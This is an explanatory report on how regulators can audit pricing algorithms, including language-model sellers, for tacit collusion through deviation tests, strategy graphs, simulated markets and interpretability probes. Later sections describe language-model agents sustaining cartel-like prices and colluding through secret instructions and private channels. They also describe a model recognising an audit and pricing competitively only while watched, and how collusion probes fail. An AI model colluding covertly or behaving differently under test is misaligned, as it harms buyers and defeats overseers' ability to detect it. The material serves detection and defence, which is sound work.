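In October 2026 Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published the largest audit of these responses so far, on 1,024 pairs that they had trained in the Calvano market and frozen. The familiar response appeared again, with the rival's price falling after a forced one-round cut in 1,013 pairs and both prices returning to their old pattern in 1,006. The cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%.

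The next test forced one firm's price up to the monopoly price. In 960 pairs the rival's price still fell, from about 1.78 to 1.51, and then both prices returned to their earlier levels.

Two frozen tables lead from each state to exactly one next state, so the prices must eventually repeat. These repeating prices, either a single pair of prices or a cycle, are called an attractor. Tracing every pair of tables from all 225 starting states showed that 914 pairs had only one attractor. Such a pair goes back to its usual prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that a punishment has ended. Even tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 rounds instead of 5.

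The most important test was an exact best-response check. In the deviation test, program 1 cuts its price once and then goes back to its old table. A firm that wanted to exploit its rival would also choose every later price with the rival's responses in mind. Since the rival's table is frozen, a computer can find the best possible plan by solving

$$V(s) = \max_{p}\big[\pi(p, r(s)) + \delta\,V(p, r(s))\big]$$

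for all 225 states. Here s is the last round's pair of prices, r(s) is the price the rival's table gives in that state, π is the profit from charging p against it, and V is the most the firm can earn from that state onwards. The next state is simply the pair (p, r(s)). In the two-price example, solving this for firm 2 gives the plan of undercutting forever, with its 9% gain.

In the trained pairs, the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by up to 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing a best response, and both programs were doing so in only one pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the programs never try the price cuts that would be profitable. As the programs make fewer random picks during training, they visit fewer states, and their estimates for the others stay close to where they started.

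These findings conflict with the 2020 study, in which about half of the pairs were playing best responses at their usual prices and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that Calvano and colleagues measured the gain from changing one price at a time, whereas they themselves measured the gain from a whole plan. If so, both results can be right, because a firm may have no profitable single change at its usual prices and still gain from a plan that takes both programs into states where the rival's table is poorly trained.

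Shorter training explains part of the gap. Retraining five pairs with the original stopping rule reduced the average gain to 10.4%. Five pairs is a very small sample, but the trained tables are public, so other researchers can check the main calculation.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues had already defended their interpretation against a different objection, from the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, who had argued that high prices depend on how a program updates its estimates. Prices set by short-sighted programs fell to the competitive level if the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged.

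In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply by separating genuine from spurious collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the distinction, collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues say that the programs in the disputed study explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

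They had two main pieces of evidence, the response to forced cuts and the fall in prices when programs give less weight to future profit. The 2026 audit weakens the first but doesn't address the second, because all its programs had a discount factor of 0.95. A failure to discover profitable price cuts would not by itself explain why impatient programs discover them more often than patient ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take a middle position and call the deterrence incomplete. They treat the collusion as genuine in the sense that a single price cut loses money, but spurious in the sense that the best deviation plan is profitable.

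High prices can also persist when agents cannot punish a rival's price cuts. Arslan and colleagues hid each agent's prices from its rival in half of their runs. Agents that kept the same rival throughout training still settled at 1.66 on average, while agents that changed rivals settled at 1.58. For the agents that kept the same rival, a forced price cut raised profit immediately and drew no response in 80% of tests. A regulator who tested only for punishment would miss the problem, but would find it by testing whether price cuts are profitable. Memoryless programs priced close to the competitive level in the Calvano market, so the result may depend on the set-up.

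*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* warns that an auditor who only checks whether a policy's inputs include rivals' prices may miss collusion, because algorithms can learn schemes in which they punish their own price cuts.

### Mapping every state

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose an audit that needs no forced price cuts and no estimates of demand or cost. The auditor queries both frozen policies at every state and builds a strategy graph by drawing an arrow from each state to the one that follows it.

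The smallest example has three prices: low (the Nash price), high (the monopoly price) and one halfway between. Two firms with three prices each give nine states. In the competitive graph, all nine arrows point to the state where both firms charge the low price, including that state's arrow to itself, so both firms charge the low price next whatever they charged last time.

In the collusive graph, the state where both firms charge the high price and the state where both charge the low price each point to the high-price state. The other seven states point to the low-price state. So if one firm undercuts, both charge the low price in the next round and the high price in the round after.

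Maximum betweenness separates the two graphs best. For each state outside the attractor, the auditor counts how many states pass through it on the way to the attractor, including the state itself. The largest count is the maximum betweenness. In the competitive graph, every state goes straight to the attractor, so each count is 1. In the collusive graph, seven other states pass through the low-price state, so its count is 8.

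| Measure | Competitive graph | Collusive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | 1 | 8 |
| Arrows into the attractor, including its own | 9 | 2 |
| Average number of steps to the attractor | 0.89 | 1.67 |

These small graphs also help with the dispute over learned punishment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn show a similar equilibrium in which both firms normally charge the middle price. If one firm raises its price, both charge the low price in the next round, as they do after a cut. In all 25 equilibria where firms charge the monopoly price, all nine states lead to a single attractor. A price war after a forced rise and a single attractor are therefore both compatible with real punishment. They make the drop and return in prices weaker evidence of punishment, but only the profitable plans are direct evidence against a working deterrent.

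Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Maximum betweenness had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit-based Collusion Index, so it accounted for a bit less than half of the variation in the index. The correlation was −0.67 for the number of arrows into the attractor and 0.57 for the average number of steps. The correlation for maximum betweenness was 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.95 but only 0.06 at 0.1, where prices were rarely high. A different learning algorithm with five prices gave similar results.

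Eschenbaum and Meylahn call their method a screen. They offer no cut-off above which a graph counts as collusive, and an auditor can't tell from a graph's shape whether the attractor's price is high. A bottleneck can also come from an operational constraint or from an arbitrary response in a state that the programs rarely visited in training. In the Calvano market, where prices climb back gradually, the bottleneck may be the last step of the climb rather than the price war. The auditor should therefore look up the prices at the bottleneck before drawing a conclusion.

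More seriously, the method can miss firms that keep prices high. The three-price game has 101 equilibria, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn class 28 of them as competitive because the largest group of connected states leads to the low price. In 27 of those 28, the firms can also charge a higher price indefinitely, and if either departs from it once, both charge the low price forever. The measures leave out this higher price because it forms a small, separate part of the graph, so two firms could charge it for years and pass the screen.

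Programs rarely learn such permanent punishments. In 97.7% of the trained pairs, the prices the programs reached belonged to the largest group. An auditor can also guard against the problem by starting a deviation test from the prices the firms actually charge, since a permanent punishment would appear as a price war that never ends.

### Punishment as evidence of a collusive tendency

The clearest result for an authority would be finding that a rival's policy answers a price cut with a larger cut than an ordinary competitor would make, and that even the best plan for undercutting it is unprofitable. A firm facing that policy has nothing to gain from competing on price, so the high price will probably last. This would be strong evidence of a collusive tendency against this particular rival, and it would show the credible deterrent that the European Commission looks for in collective dominance.

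The trained pairs in the 2026 audit would be a harder case, because a simple price cut lost money, which deters a manager from trying a one-day sale, but the best plan gained 17.5%. No real firm could calculate that plan without a copy of its rival's policy, so a court might reasonably give more weight to simple cuts. Testing only one-round cuts is still too narrow, because a manager can also keep a price low for a month. Frick's check on neural-network sellers has this limitation.

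If the rival doesn't respond, the authority has no evidence of punishment, but buyers still pay the high price. An American plaintiff might then argue that the firm acted against its own interest by passing up a profitable price cut, which courts can treat as a plus factor. The firm could answer that nobody there knew the cut would be profitable.

Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that a defendant could also use the correction for ordinary competition. If the authority has not subtracted the response of a seller that maximises only its current profit, the defence can argue that much of the supposed retaliation is ordinary competition.

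Finally, a tendency has to hold across a stated range of rivals, but each deviation test covers only one pair of policies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired policies from separate training runs, most of the price increase disappeared. Evidence of punishment between two firms' policies therefore doesn't show that either policy would keep prices high against a third.

### From 225 states to a neural network

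The number of states grows exponentially with the number of firms and the rounds of memory. If n firms each choose from m prices and react to the last l rounds, there are m to the power of n × l states. Two firms with 15 prices and one round of memory have 225 states, but four firms with the same 15 prices and two rounds of memory have about 2.6 billion. Hotel software also takes in occupancy, dates and market conditions. Nobody can draw the full strategy graph of such a policy, and a sample of its states may miss the bottleneck. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect real algorithms to compress their inputs, because the full list of states would be too long for the algorithms to learn from as well. An auditor might be able to use the compressed version.

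Deviation tests scale much better, because the auditor only has to follow what happens after each forced price cut. The auditor can start from situations in the price log, force a cut and run the policies forward. The auditor also needs to run a copy of the market without the cut for comparison, because demand may change during the test and some policies cycle between prices or choose them at random. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes earlier forced-cut experiments in which neural-network sellers also lowered their prices after a rival's cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say it remains an open question whether such sellers learn real punishment, since the argument about attractors depends on a finite table.

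An auditor can't solve the best-response equation exactly for a large network, but can train another program to exploit the frozen rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that this works on simple algorithms, and that the profitable strategy is more complicated than a single price cut. Finding a profitable plan shows that the rival can be exploited, but failing to find one is inconclusive because a better program might succeed.

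*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* treats a policy that a rival can exploit as a sign of collusion, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso see a rival's profitable plan as a sign that nothing enforces the high price. The two readings are compatible, because a price can be well above the competitive level even when nothing enforces it.

### Language-model sellers

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor can't tell from a single run whether a forced price cut caused a later price change. To solve this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made two copies of the market, including each agent's history and notes, and forced a price cut in only one. Both copies used the same random numbers, so any difference between them came from the cut. They compared the rival's response with that of a seller that maximises its current profit, which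 lowers its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the forced cut.

Some of their agents were language models that followed a prompt. Others were small models they trained by reinforcement learning, either against copies of themselves or against scripted rivals. One scripted rival played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price. Another, a cheater, undercut the monopoly price in about half the rounds unless a price war deterred it. After training, the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself.

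| Seller | Collusion Index (profits) | Rival's price cut per unit of forced cut | Did the forced cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning program | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 | No in four of nine runs |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |

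The two agents with an index of 0.96 charged almost the same price, twice their cost, and earned about the same profit, so no one could distinguish them from price records. The agent trained against tit-for-tat had learned to avoid punishment but never punished anyone, so a rival could undercut it without retaliation. The agent trained against the cheater had learned to match price cuts, and a pair of such agents sometimes kept each other's prices high. This protection was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were profitable and only larger ones lost money. None of the language models learned on its own to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, because they almost never tried it during training.

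Tran and Yu concluded that only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B also lowered its price after a rival's cut by more than an ordinary competitor would, but so did a version of it that considered only the current round and so had no reason to punish. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Several open models also mentioned them, though less often, but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price. Tran and Yu did not test other companies' leading models.

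Tran and Yu's conclusion about Q-learning programs contradicts that of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Tran and Yu count any response as enforcement if it is larger than an ordinary competitor's and makes a one-round cut unprofitable, and Q-learning programs easily meet that standard. They don't ask whether a longer plan would be profitable. An authority would have to choose a definition before running the test, because whether the same frozen tables pass depends on which one it uses.

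The reliability of cloning also depends on who runs the model. When Tran and Yu ran open models on their own servers, two identical copies of a market gave the same answers in 94 to 98% of calls. Through OpenAI's interface the figure was 23 to 45%, which made the results noisier. A seller that punishes only repeated or very large price cuts could also pass a test that uses a single moderate cut. If a firm's agent can't be copied, the auditor would have to rebuild its market artificially or compare similar real markets, and either would give less precise results.

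## Running the algorithm in a simulated market

A deviation test records how two frozen policies react to each other, starting from the prices they already charge. To learn what a policy would do against another rival, or after demand has changed, an auditor has to run it under those conditions. The auditor can do this in a simulation sandbox, an artificial market that the authority controls. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues suggested that agencies and courts could test an algorithm in a close replica of the industry under investigation, which nobody can do with a human manager. They expected such tests to reduce the risk of condemning innocent firms.

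### What the auditor has to build

The firm supplies its own software, and the auditor has to supply the rest of the market.

| Part | What the auditor decides | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Demand model | How much each seller sells at each combination of prices | Estimates from past sales |
| Costs | What each unit costs each seller | Accounts, or the cost entered in the pricing software |
| Rivals | Which policies set the other prices | Copies from competitors, or stand-ins |
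| Timing | When each seller sees prices and can change its own | Time stamps in price logs |
| Learning | Whether the policies keep updating during the run | The firm's update schedule |
| Random seeds | Starting prices and other random choices | The auditor |

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. If the software runs on the auditor's own machines, the same seed should reproduce the same run, so the firm can check the authority's results.

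Each run produces a record of prices, sales and profits, from which the auditor can calculate the Collusion Index, how long prices took to settle and how much buyers overpaid. The index is easy to calculate because an auditor who built the market knows its Nash and monopoly prices. It is harder to tell whether the artificial market resembles the real one.

### A specimen protocol

Suppose an authority audits an online seller that has one main competitor. It could run the seller's policy against five sets of rivals:

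- the competitor's actual policy;
- a copy of the seller's own policy;
- a policy of the same design from a separate training run;
- a simple program that always maximises its current profit;
- a language model with a plain instruction to maximise profit.

The regulator could repeat each pairing under four versions of demand. The table uses the logit formula from the standard experiment, with a cost of 1 and one change at a time. The last column shows the price-based Collusion Index if both sellers charge 1.60.

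| Demand setting | Nash price | Monopoly price | Index at 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.28 |
| Products closer substitutes (μ = 0.20) | 1.391 | 1.891 | 0.42 |
| Products more distinct (μ = 0.30) | 1.546 | 1.968 | 0.13 |
| Buying nothing more appealing (a₀ = 0.25) | 1.443 | 1.750 | 0.51 |

The same price scores 0.13 under one assumption about buyers and 0.51 under another, so the authority should publish all four results.

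The auditor runs every combination with learning off, to examine the policy as it stands, and with learning on, to see where it would go. With 30 random seeds for each combination, the total is

5 × 4 × 2 × 30 = 1,200 runs.

These runs fall into 40 groups of 30. Across the 1,024 pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained, the index had a standard deviation of 0.184. At that level of variation, 30 runs would estimate a group's average to within about 0.07, and ten runs to within about 0.13. The auditor doesn't need random seeds to test two frozen tables, because they can be started from all 225 states and the results averaged.

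The computing time depends on the software. Training a pair of Q-learning programs takes a few seconds, so 1,200 runs would take an hour or two. Language models are far slower. Keppo and colleagues needed 2,235 hours for 100 runs of at most 1,000 rounds each. At that rate, 1,200 runs would take about 26,800 hours, which is about three years on one machine or 11 days on a hundred.

### Pairing a policy with strangers

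Rematching means testing a trained policy against rivals it did not train with. Software trained offline faces such rivals whenever a firm starts using it, since the firm's real competitors were not in the simulator. Three teams have tried rematching on Q-learning programs.

| Study | Learning during the test | Index with original partner | Index with new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues (profits) | On, without random price picks | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first, then rising |
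| Eschenbaum and colleagues (profits) | Off | 0.70 to 0.87 | About 0 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (prices) | Off | 0.669 | 0.134 |

The 2026 test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the largest, with 2,000 random matchings. Its index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, more steeply than the index in the 2020 study, but the 2026 index is based on price and the 2020 index on profit. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53. If both sellers charged that price, the profit-based index would be about 0.22, which is close to the 2020 result.

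Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, 2022) found that collusion between mismatched programs did not survive on average, and profits fell to the Nash level. Their sellers chose from 20 prices over a much wider range, up to about 2.7, which may be why the mismatched programs did worse.

The programs fail with new partners because each has learned to respond to the prices its own partner tends to charge. Another pair may settle on the same high price but respond quite differently to other prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one program from each of two pairs that had settled on the same high price, then traced what the new pair would do from every state. The new pair could reach several outcomes, none of them at the old price. In the 2026 test, pairings of programs that had settled on the same price did no better than other pairings, with an index of 0.138.

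Small changes in the market have a similar effect. Eschenbaum and colleagues also ran competitions between programs that had trained with different costs, between 1 and 1.7 per unit. They designed demand so that the possible profits stayed the same and a program only had to shift its prices to suit the rival's cost. The index still fell by 72% on average.

If the programs can keep learning, high prices return. In the 2020 rematch, the programs settled again in less than a tenth of their original training time, at a somewhat lower index. They regained the old level when the researchers switched the random price picks back on. The recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, which is years at one price change an hour but weeks at one a minute. The authority therefore needs to know how often the firm changes its prices before deciding which half of the protocol matters more.

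Some designs transfer to new rivals without relearning. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program remember only its own last price. With the higher costs, the programs still learned to earn well above the Nash profit, and this time the result was almost identical with a new partner, because a simple pattern is less tailored to one rival. An authority that ordered firms to delete rivals' prices from their software could therefore make it easier for high prices to carry over to new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the authority should look for coordination over how firms design their algorithms, for instance among pricing specialists who know one another's work.

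Scripted rivals are an easy substitute for real ones, but they can make a policy look harmless. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran their frozen programs against nine of them and got an average index of 0.155. One rival charged a high price until the program undercut it, then charged the Nash price permanently. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds. An auditor who had used only these rivals would have cleared nearly all the programs, even though they kept prices high with their own partners.

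### Rivals of different kinds

Language models seem to need less training together, but their prices also depend on the rival. Keppo and colleagues found that two identical, patient sellers priced about 22% above the Nash price, compared with 7 to 10% when the sellers differed in patience or in access to price data. The increase was 2% against a Q-learning program that had stopped learning and 8% against one that kept learning, though neither of those pairings settled within 1,000 rounds.

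Other differences between the models left prices high. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached a lift of 21%, almost the same as two equal models, though they took 458 rounds instead of 195. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. An authority can't assume a market is safe just because its sellers use different software.

When Keppo and colleagues added sellers, they still measured every lift against the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, so the choice of benchmark affects the results. The last two columns show the results recalculated to account for this, assuming that they kept the standard demand formula.

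| Sellers | Average price | Lift as published | Nash price for that number | Index (prices) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 0.26 |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers' prices were about a quarter of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, although they look competitive at 3%. Their prices may really have been higher, because they never settled and 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round.

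### Timing

In the standard experiment, both sellers change their prices at the same time, which rarely happens in shops. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each Q-learning seller change its price at random times. They varied the chance, from 0 to 100%, that when one seller changed its price, the other did too.

The effect of moving together depended on what the sellers could observe. Programs with no memory of prices kept prices high when they moved together and close to competitive when they moved separately. When two such programs both charge low prices, they gradually lower their estimates of what a low price earns. Eventually both switch to a high price at about the same time and find that it earns more. If only one can move at a time, the one that raises its price loses its customers and goes back. Programs that saw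 only the rival's average price since their own last change also needed nearly simultaneous moves to keep prices high. But programs that saw the rival's current price kept a very high index even when they never moved together.

A sandbox with one shared clock can therefore produce high prices that the real market would not sustain. The auditor should take the timing from the firms' logs and find out how fresh their data on competitors are. Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten sessions for each setting with memory, so their exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast between the two kinds of information is large.

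The same work is relevant to Western Australia's rule that petrol stations must change their prices once a day, all at the same time. The rule was meant to help drivers compare prices, but most academic studies find that it raised them. Germany publishes petrol prices without requiring stations to change them simultaneously, and publication increased competition there, according to Conjeaud and colleagues.

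### Why the authority needs the rivals' policies

In all these experiments, the index measures a group of policies run with a particular timing, and it may be poor evidence about any one of them. Suppose a policy scores 0.67 with its usual competitor and 0.13 with each of the other four rivals in the protocol. The average is 0.24, which a firm could fairly cite as a sign that its software is mostly competitive. But customers buy in the market where the index is 0.67. The average measures the policy's tendency to collude across that range of rivals, while the score with the usual competitor is evidence about what buyers are paying now.

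The audited firm cannot hand over its competitor's policy, so the authority has to get it from the competitor. Whether it can legally demand the policy depends on the country. The authority can run both policies together without showing either firm the other's software. If it tested each firm separately against substitute policies, it would probably miss any coordination between them, and both firms would pass while prices in their shared market stayed high.

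If a competitor sets its prices by hand or has deleted the old version of its software, the auditor can train an imitation on its price records. The imitation will be least reliable at predicting how the competitor would respond to a price cut, which matters most, because a record of steady prices contains little information about it. The auditor could look for past price cuts in the log and check the imitation against the competitor's responses to them.

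### Proposals for official testing

*Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017), a note for the OECD, proposes an "algorithmic collusion incubator". An agency would collect the pricing algorithms in use in a market, or have its own programs shadow them until the responses matched. It would then change one condition at a time, for example by adding a seller with a different discount factor or slowing down price changes, and see whether high prices lasted.

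The incubator is a way to choose remedies, and its results would not by themselves show that a firm had done anything wrong. Ezrachi and Stucke concede that it would be fairly static, because real markets change and firms update their software. Still, their own example suggests it is worth having. They consider limiting how often sellers can change their prices, so that a discounter has time to win customers, but point out that a large seller could undercut the discounter, which would be stuck with its price until the next permitted change. A simulation could compare the two effects before anyone wrote the rule.

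The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban certain pricing algorithms outright, above all those that reward high prices and punish low ones. Unlike a manager's strategy, which nobody can observe, an algorithm's strategy is contained in its software. An authority could therefore examine the code or use what Harrington calls dynamic testing, feeding the algorithm data and checking whether the prices it returns have the prohibited property. Under Harrington's rule, a deviation test inside the sandbox would matter more than the index, because a high index can occur without punishment.

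Riemer and colleagues want tests before the software is used. They argue that authorities should presume that language models that reason in text before answering will collude, and that a firm should have to obtain a behavioural certificate before such a model makes market decisions. They leave the design of the test to others, but set out some principles:

- The test markets must stay off the public internet and change often, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
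- The examiner judges prices and profits and ignores the model's stated reasons.
- The model has to price close to the Nash price, and low profits alone are not enough.
- It has to face varied opponents, including copies of itself and sellers known to be collusive or competitive.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and extra instructions or further training void it.

The small model charged high but erratic prices when told to avoid collusion, and it might have passed a test that lacked the rule about low profits.

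A narrow certificate, for one product, prompt and region, would be more reliable than a broad one for a model in all its uses, but it would take a lot of computing time. At Keppo and colleagues' speed, a firm that changed its prompt every month and repeated the specimen protocol each time would use more than 320,000 machine-hours a year. Faster models would reduce that total, and an examiner could run a short test after small changes. A more basic weakness is that a certificate covers one firm's model, while the high prices may depend on which competitors it competes against. Testing against varied competitors reduces this risk, but the examiner can't include a competitor's model that doesn't exist yet.

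### Regulatory sandboxes

In the EU's AI Act, a "regulatory sandbox" is instead a program in which a developer tries out a new AI system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. The developer applies, follows an agreed plan, receives guidance and leaves with a report it can use to show that its system complies with the Act. If it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority does not fine it for breaching the Act during the trial.

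This arrangement helps a firm that is unsure whether its product is lawful. It would be little help in a price-fixing investigation, because a firm that suspects that its software keeps prices high has no reason to apply. The arrangement also has no built-in rivals or demand model, so a developer could complete the trial without anyone learning how its system sets prices when it faces a competitor.

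Pieter Van Cleynenbreugel, in *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement*, calls on competition authorities to consider an "antitrust sandbox" for pricing algorithms, because the algorithms' effects on competition are so uncertain. An authority that offered one could include tests in a simulated market. It would have to limit its feedback, since a firm that learned exactly which designs pass could choose the passing design that sets the highest prices.

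### Objections to simulated evidence

A simulation tests an algorithm only in the situations that arise during its runs. If each run of the specimen protocol lasted 1,000 rounds, the protocol would reach at most 1.2 million states. A market of four firms, each with 15 possible prices and two rounds of memory, has about 2.6 billion states, so the protocol would reach less than 0.05% of them. A simulation can also miss rare outcomes. If none of the 30 runs in a group ends with high prices, the true share of runs that would end that way could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

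More runs reduce the second problem but do little about the first. A real market also visits few of its possible states, so a better approach is to start the runs from situations in the firm's price log and force some price cuts from there. The authority only needs to know how this program behaves in the markets where the firm sells, so it can do without a general method for deciding how every possible program will behave, which the theory of computation rules out.

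The software might also behave differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. A pricing program could do the same by checking for invented product names or demand that doesn't change at weekends. A firm would have to write such a check deliberately, so the code would be strong evidence of intent. Riemer and colleagues worry about a harder case, in which a language model recognises the test without being instructed to and prices competitively until it is over. They expect the model's written reasoning to give no sign of this, and suggest examining its internal activity instead.

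Researchers exposed Volkswagen by comparing its cars' emissions on the road with the laboratory results. A competition authority can make a similar comparison by mixing situations from the firm's price log into the simulation and checking the software's prices against those the firm charged. With a language model, it has to compare the spread of many answers, because a single answer may differ by chance. A large mismatch would mean that the firm had submitted a different policy or that the policy had reacted to the test.

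The most serious objection is that the auditor has to make up the demand assumptions. In the four settings, the same price could look nearly competitive or halfway to monopoly, and a firm's lawyers would choose the setting that suits them. Riemer and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every simulation, and that accepting it consistently would mean giving up market analysis altogether. They add that simple simulated markets probably understate collusion, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that make coordination easier.

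That second reply is doubtful. The sellers in these simple experimental markets are also identical and move at the same time, and both features helped keep prices high. Retraining gives some reassurance about the learning algorithm. When Calvano and colleagues trained new programs in markets with closer substitutes, the profit-based index stayed above 0.77 even when buyers saw no difference between the products. Frozen policies are not this stable, as the 72% fall after a change in costs showed.

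The auditor can also check the simulation against the real market. When run with both firms' actual policies, the real timing and the estimated demand, the simulation should roughly reproduce the prices and sales in the logs. If the results don't match, either the demand model is wrong or the policies are not the ones in use, and the authority should not rely on any other run until it knows which.

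## Reading the network and the agent's stated reasoning

An auditor who looks inside a policy might find a rule for punishing price cuts that a simulation failed to trigger. Very little of the research that looks inside networks for collusion concerns pricing, and most of it uses tasks such as committee votes and card games.

### A table with nothing hidden

A Q-learning program in the Calvano market is the easiest case, because an auditor can print its whole table of 3,375 profit estimates. One row covers the state in which both firms have just charged 1.78. If both keep charging it, each earns 0.323 a round, which is worth 0.323/0.05 = 6.46 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the entry for 1.78 should be close to 6.46. An entry of 6.2 for 1.60 would be roughly right if the rival answers a cut with a price war, since a forced cut typically cost 3 to 4% of discounted profit. But the program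 may have stopped trying 1.60 early in training, and 6.2 may date from when the rival behaved differently. To find out, the auditor has to look up the rival's response in the rival's own table, which amounts to running a deviation test.

A regulator can use a policy's table to prove that the policy cannot punish a rival's price cut. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues, a table of 21 rows set each agent's price. For agents that could not see their rival's prices, the rows contained nothing about the rival, so those agents could not have reacted to a price cut.

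Each of these agents also had a small language model that could write messages. In the main runs, the table's preferred price always outweighed the model's, and in one check the model wrote the same sentence regardless of market conditions. An auditor who searched the messages for signs of collusion would have been looking at the wrong part of the agent.

### Which inputs move the price

A neural network turns its inputs into a price through layers of arithmetic with thousands or billions of learned numbers, called weights, so it has no table rows to look up. Deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation, two of the methods in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), produce policies of this type.

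Input attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a particular price. In the simplest version, the auditor takes a situation from the firm's log, changes one input while holding the others fixed, and records how far the price moves. Repeating this for every input gives each one a score. To check the scores, the auditor can delete the highest-scoring input across many situations and see whether prices change more than when a low-scoring input is deleted.

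Suppose a hotel's policy recommends 210 when a rival charges 200, and 202 when the rival charges 180. The recommended price moves by 0.4 for each unit change in the rival's price. An ordinary competitor in the Calvano market reacts about as strongly, so the auditor has to look for a much stronger reaction. The auditor also has to change the rival's price by a large amount, because a policy that sorts prices into bands, as the agents of Arslan and colleagues did, will not react to a change within a band.

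Attribution is more useful for tracing data. In the hotel cases, for example, it could settle whether one hotel's private figures affect a competitor's recommended price.

### A readable copy of the policy

Policy distillation trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. The auditor feeds the frozen policy thousands of situations, records its prices and fits a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to the results. The tree might be as short as the win-stay, lose-shift rule, which a judge could understand without an expert.

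The usual check on a decision tree fitted to a pricing policy is fidelity, the share of new situations in which the tree and the policy give the same price. High fidelity can mislead. If a Q-learning program has settled at 1.78, a tree fitted to its log would contain only the instruction "charge 1.78". It would match the policy in every logged round but omit any punishment for price cuts. The auditor has to include situations that follow forced price cuts and report fidelity for them separately. It also helps to run the tree in the policy's place against the same rival and compare the prices.

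A decision tree also tends to become harder to read as it imitates the network more closely. Hotel pricing software may take in dozens of inputs, and a close imitation could need thousands of branches, making it no easier to read than the network.

### Probes for collusion

Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to recognise a property of the model or its situation, such as whether the model is lying.

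Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, studied groups of four language-model agents that discussed a case and voted between two options. In half the runs, two agents had secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained probes on each agent's activations to tell colluders from honest agents, and combined the four agents' scores into one for the group. They tested the probes on subject areas left out of training, and then on different tasks.

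AUROC measures the probes' accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probes reached 1.00 on new committee cases and 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which one player signalled the count through innocent-sounding table talk. A language model that read only the conversation caught 11 of the 20 colluding card games, even after it had seen examples. The probes did worse on six other types of task, such as sabotaging a code review. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of honest groups, the best method for one model caught only 38% of colluding ones.

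Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that collusion probes detect the secret instruction rather than the decision to follow it. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. They also let some agents choose freely, and trained the goal into others' weights so that no prompt mentioned it.

| What the probe had to tell apart | AUROC |
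|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, with a probe trained as Rose and colleagues trained theirs | 0.46 |
| Colluders and refusers, with refusers included in the training | 1.00 |
| The same, after removing the instruction from the text | 0.61 |
| The same, with a probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.73 |
| Agents with a collusive goal in their weights and agents with honest training | 0.995 |

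A simple formula that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, with no access to the model, scored 0.88 at telling colluders from ordinary honest agents. Any test of a probe therefore needs honest agents that resemble the colluders in every other way.

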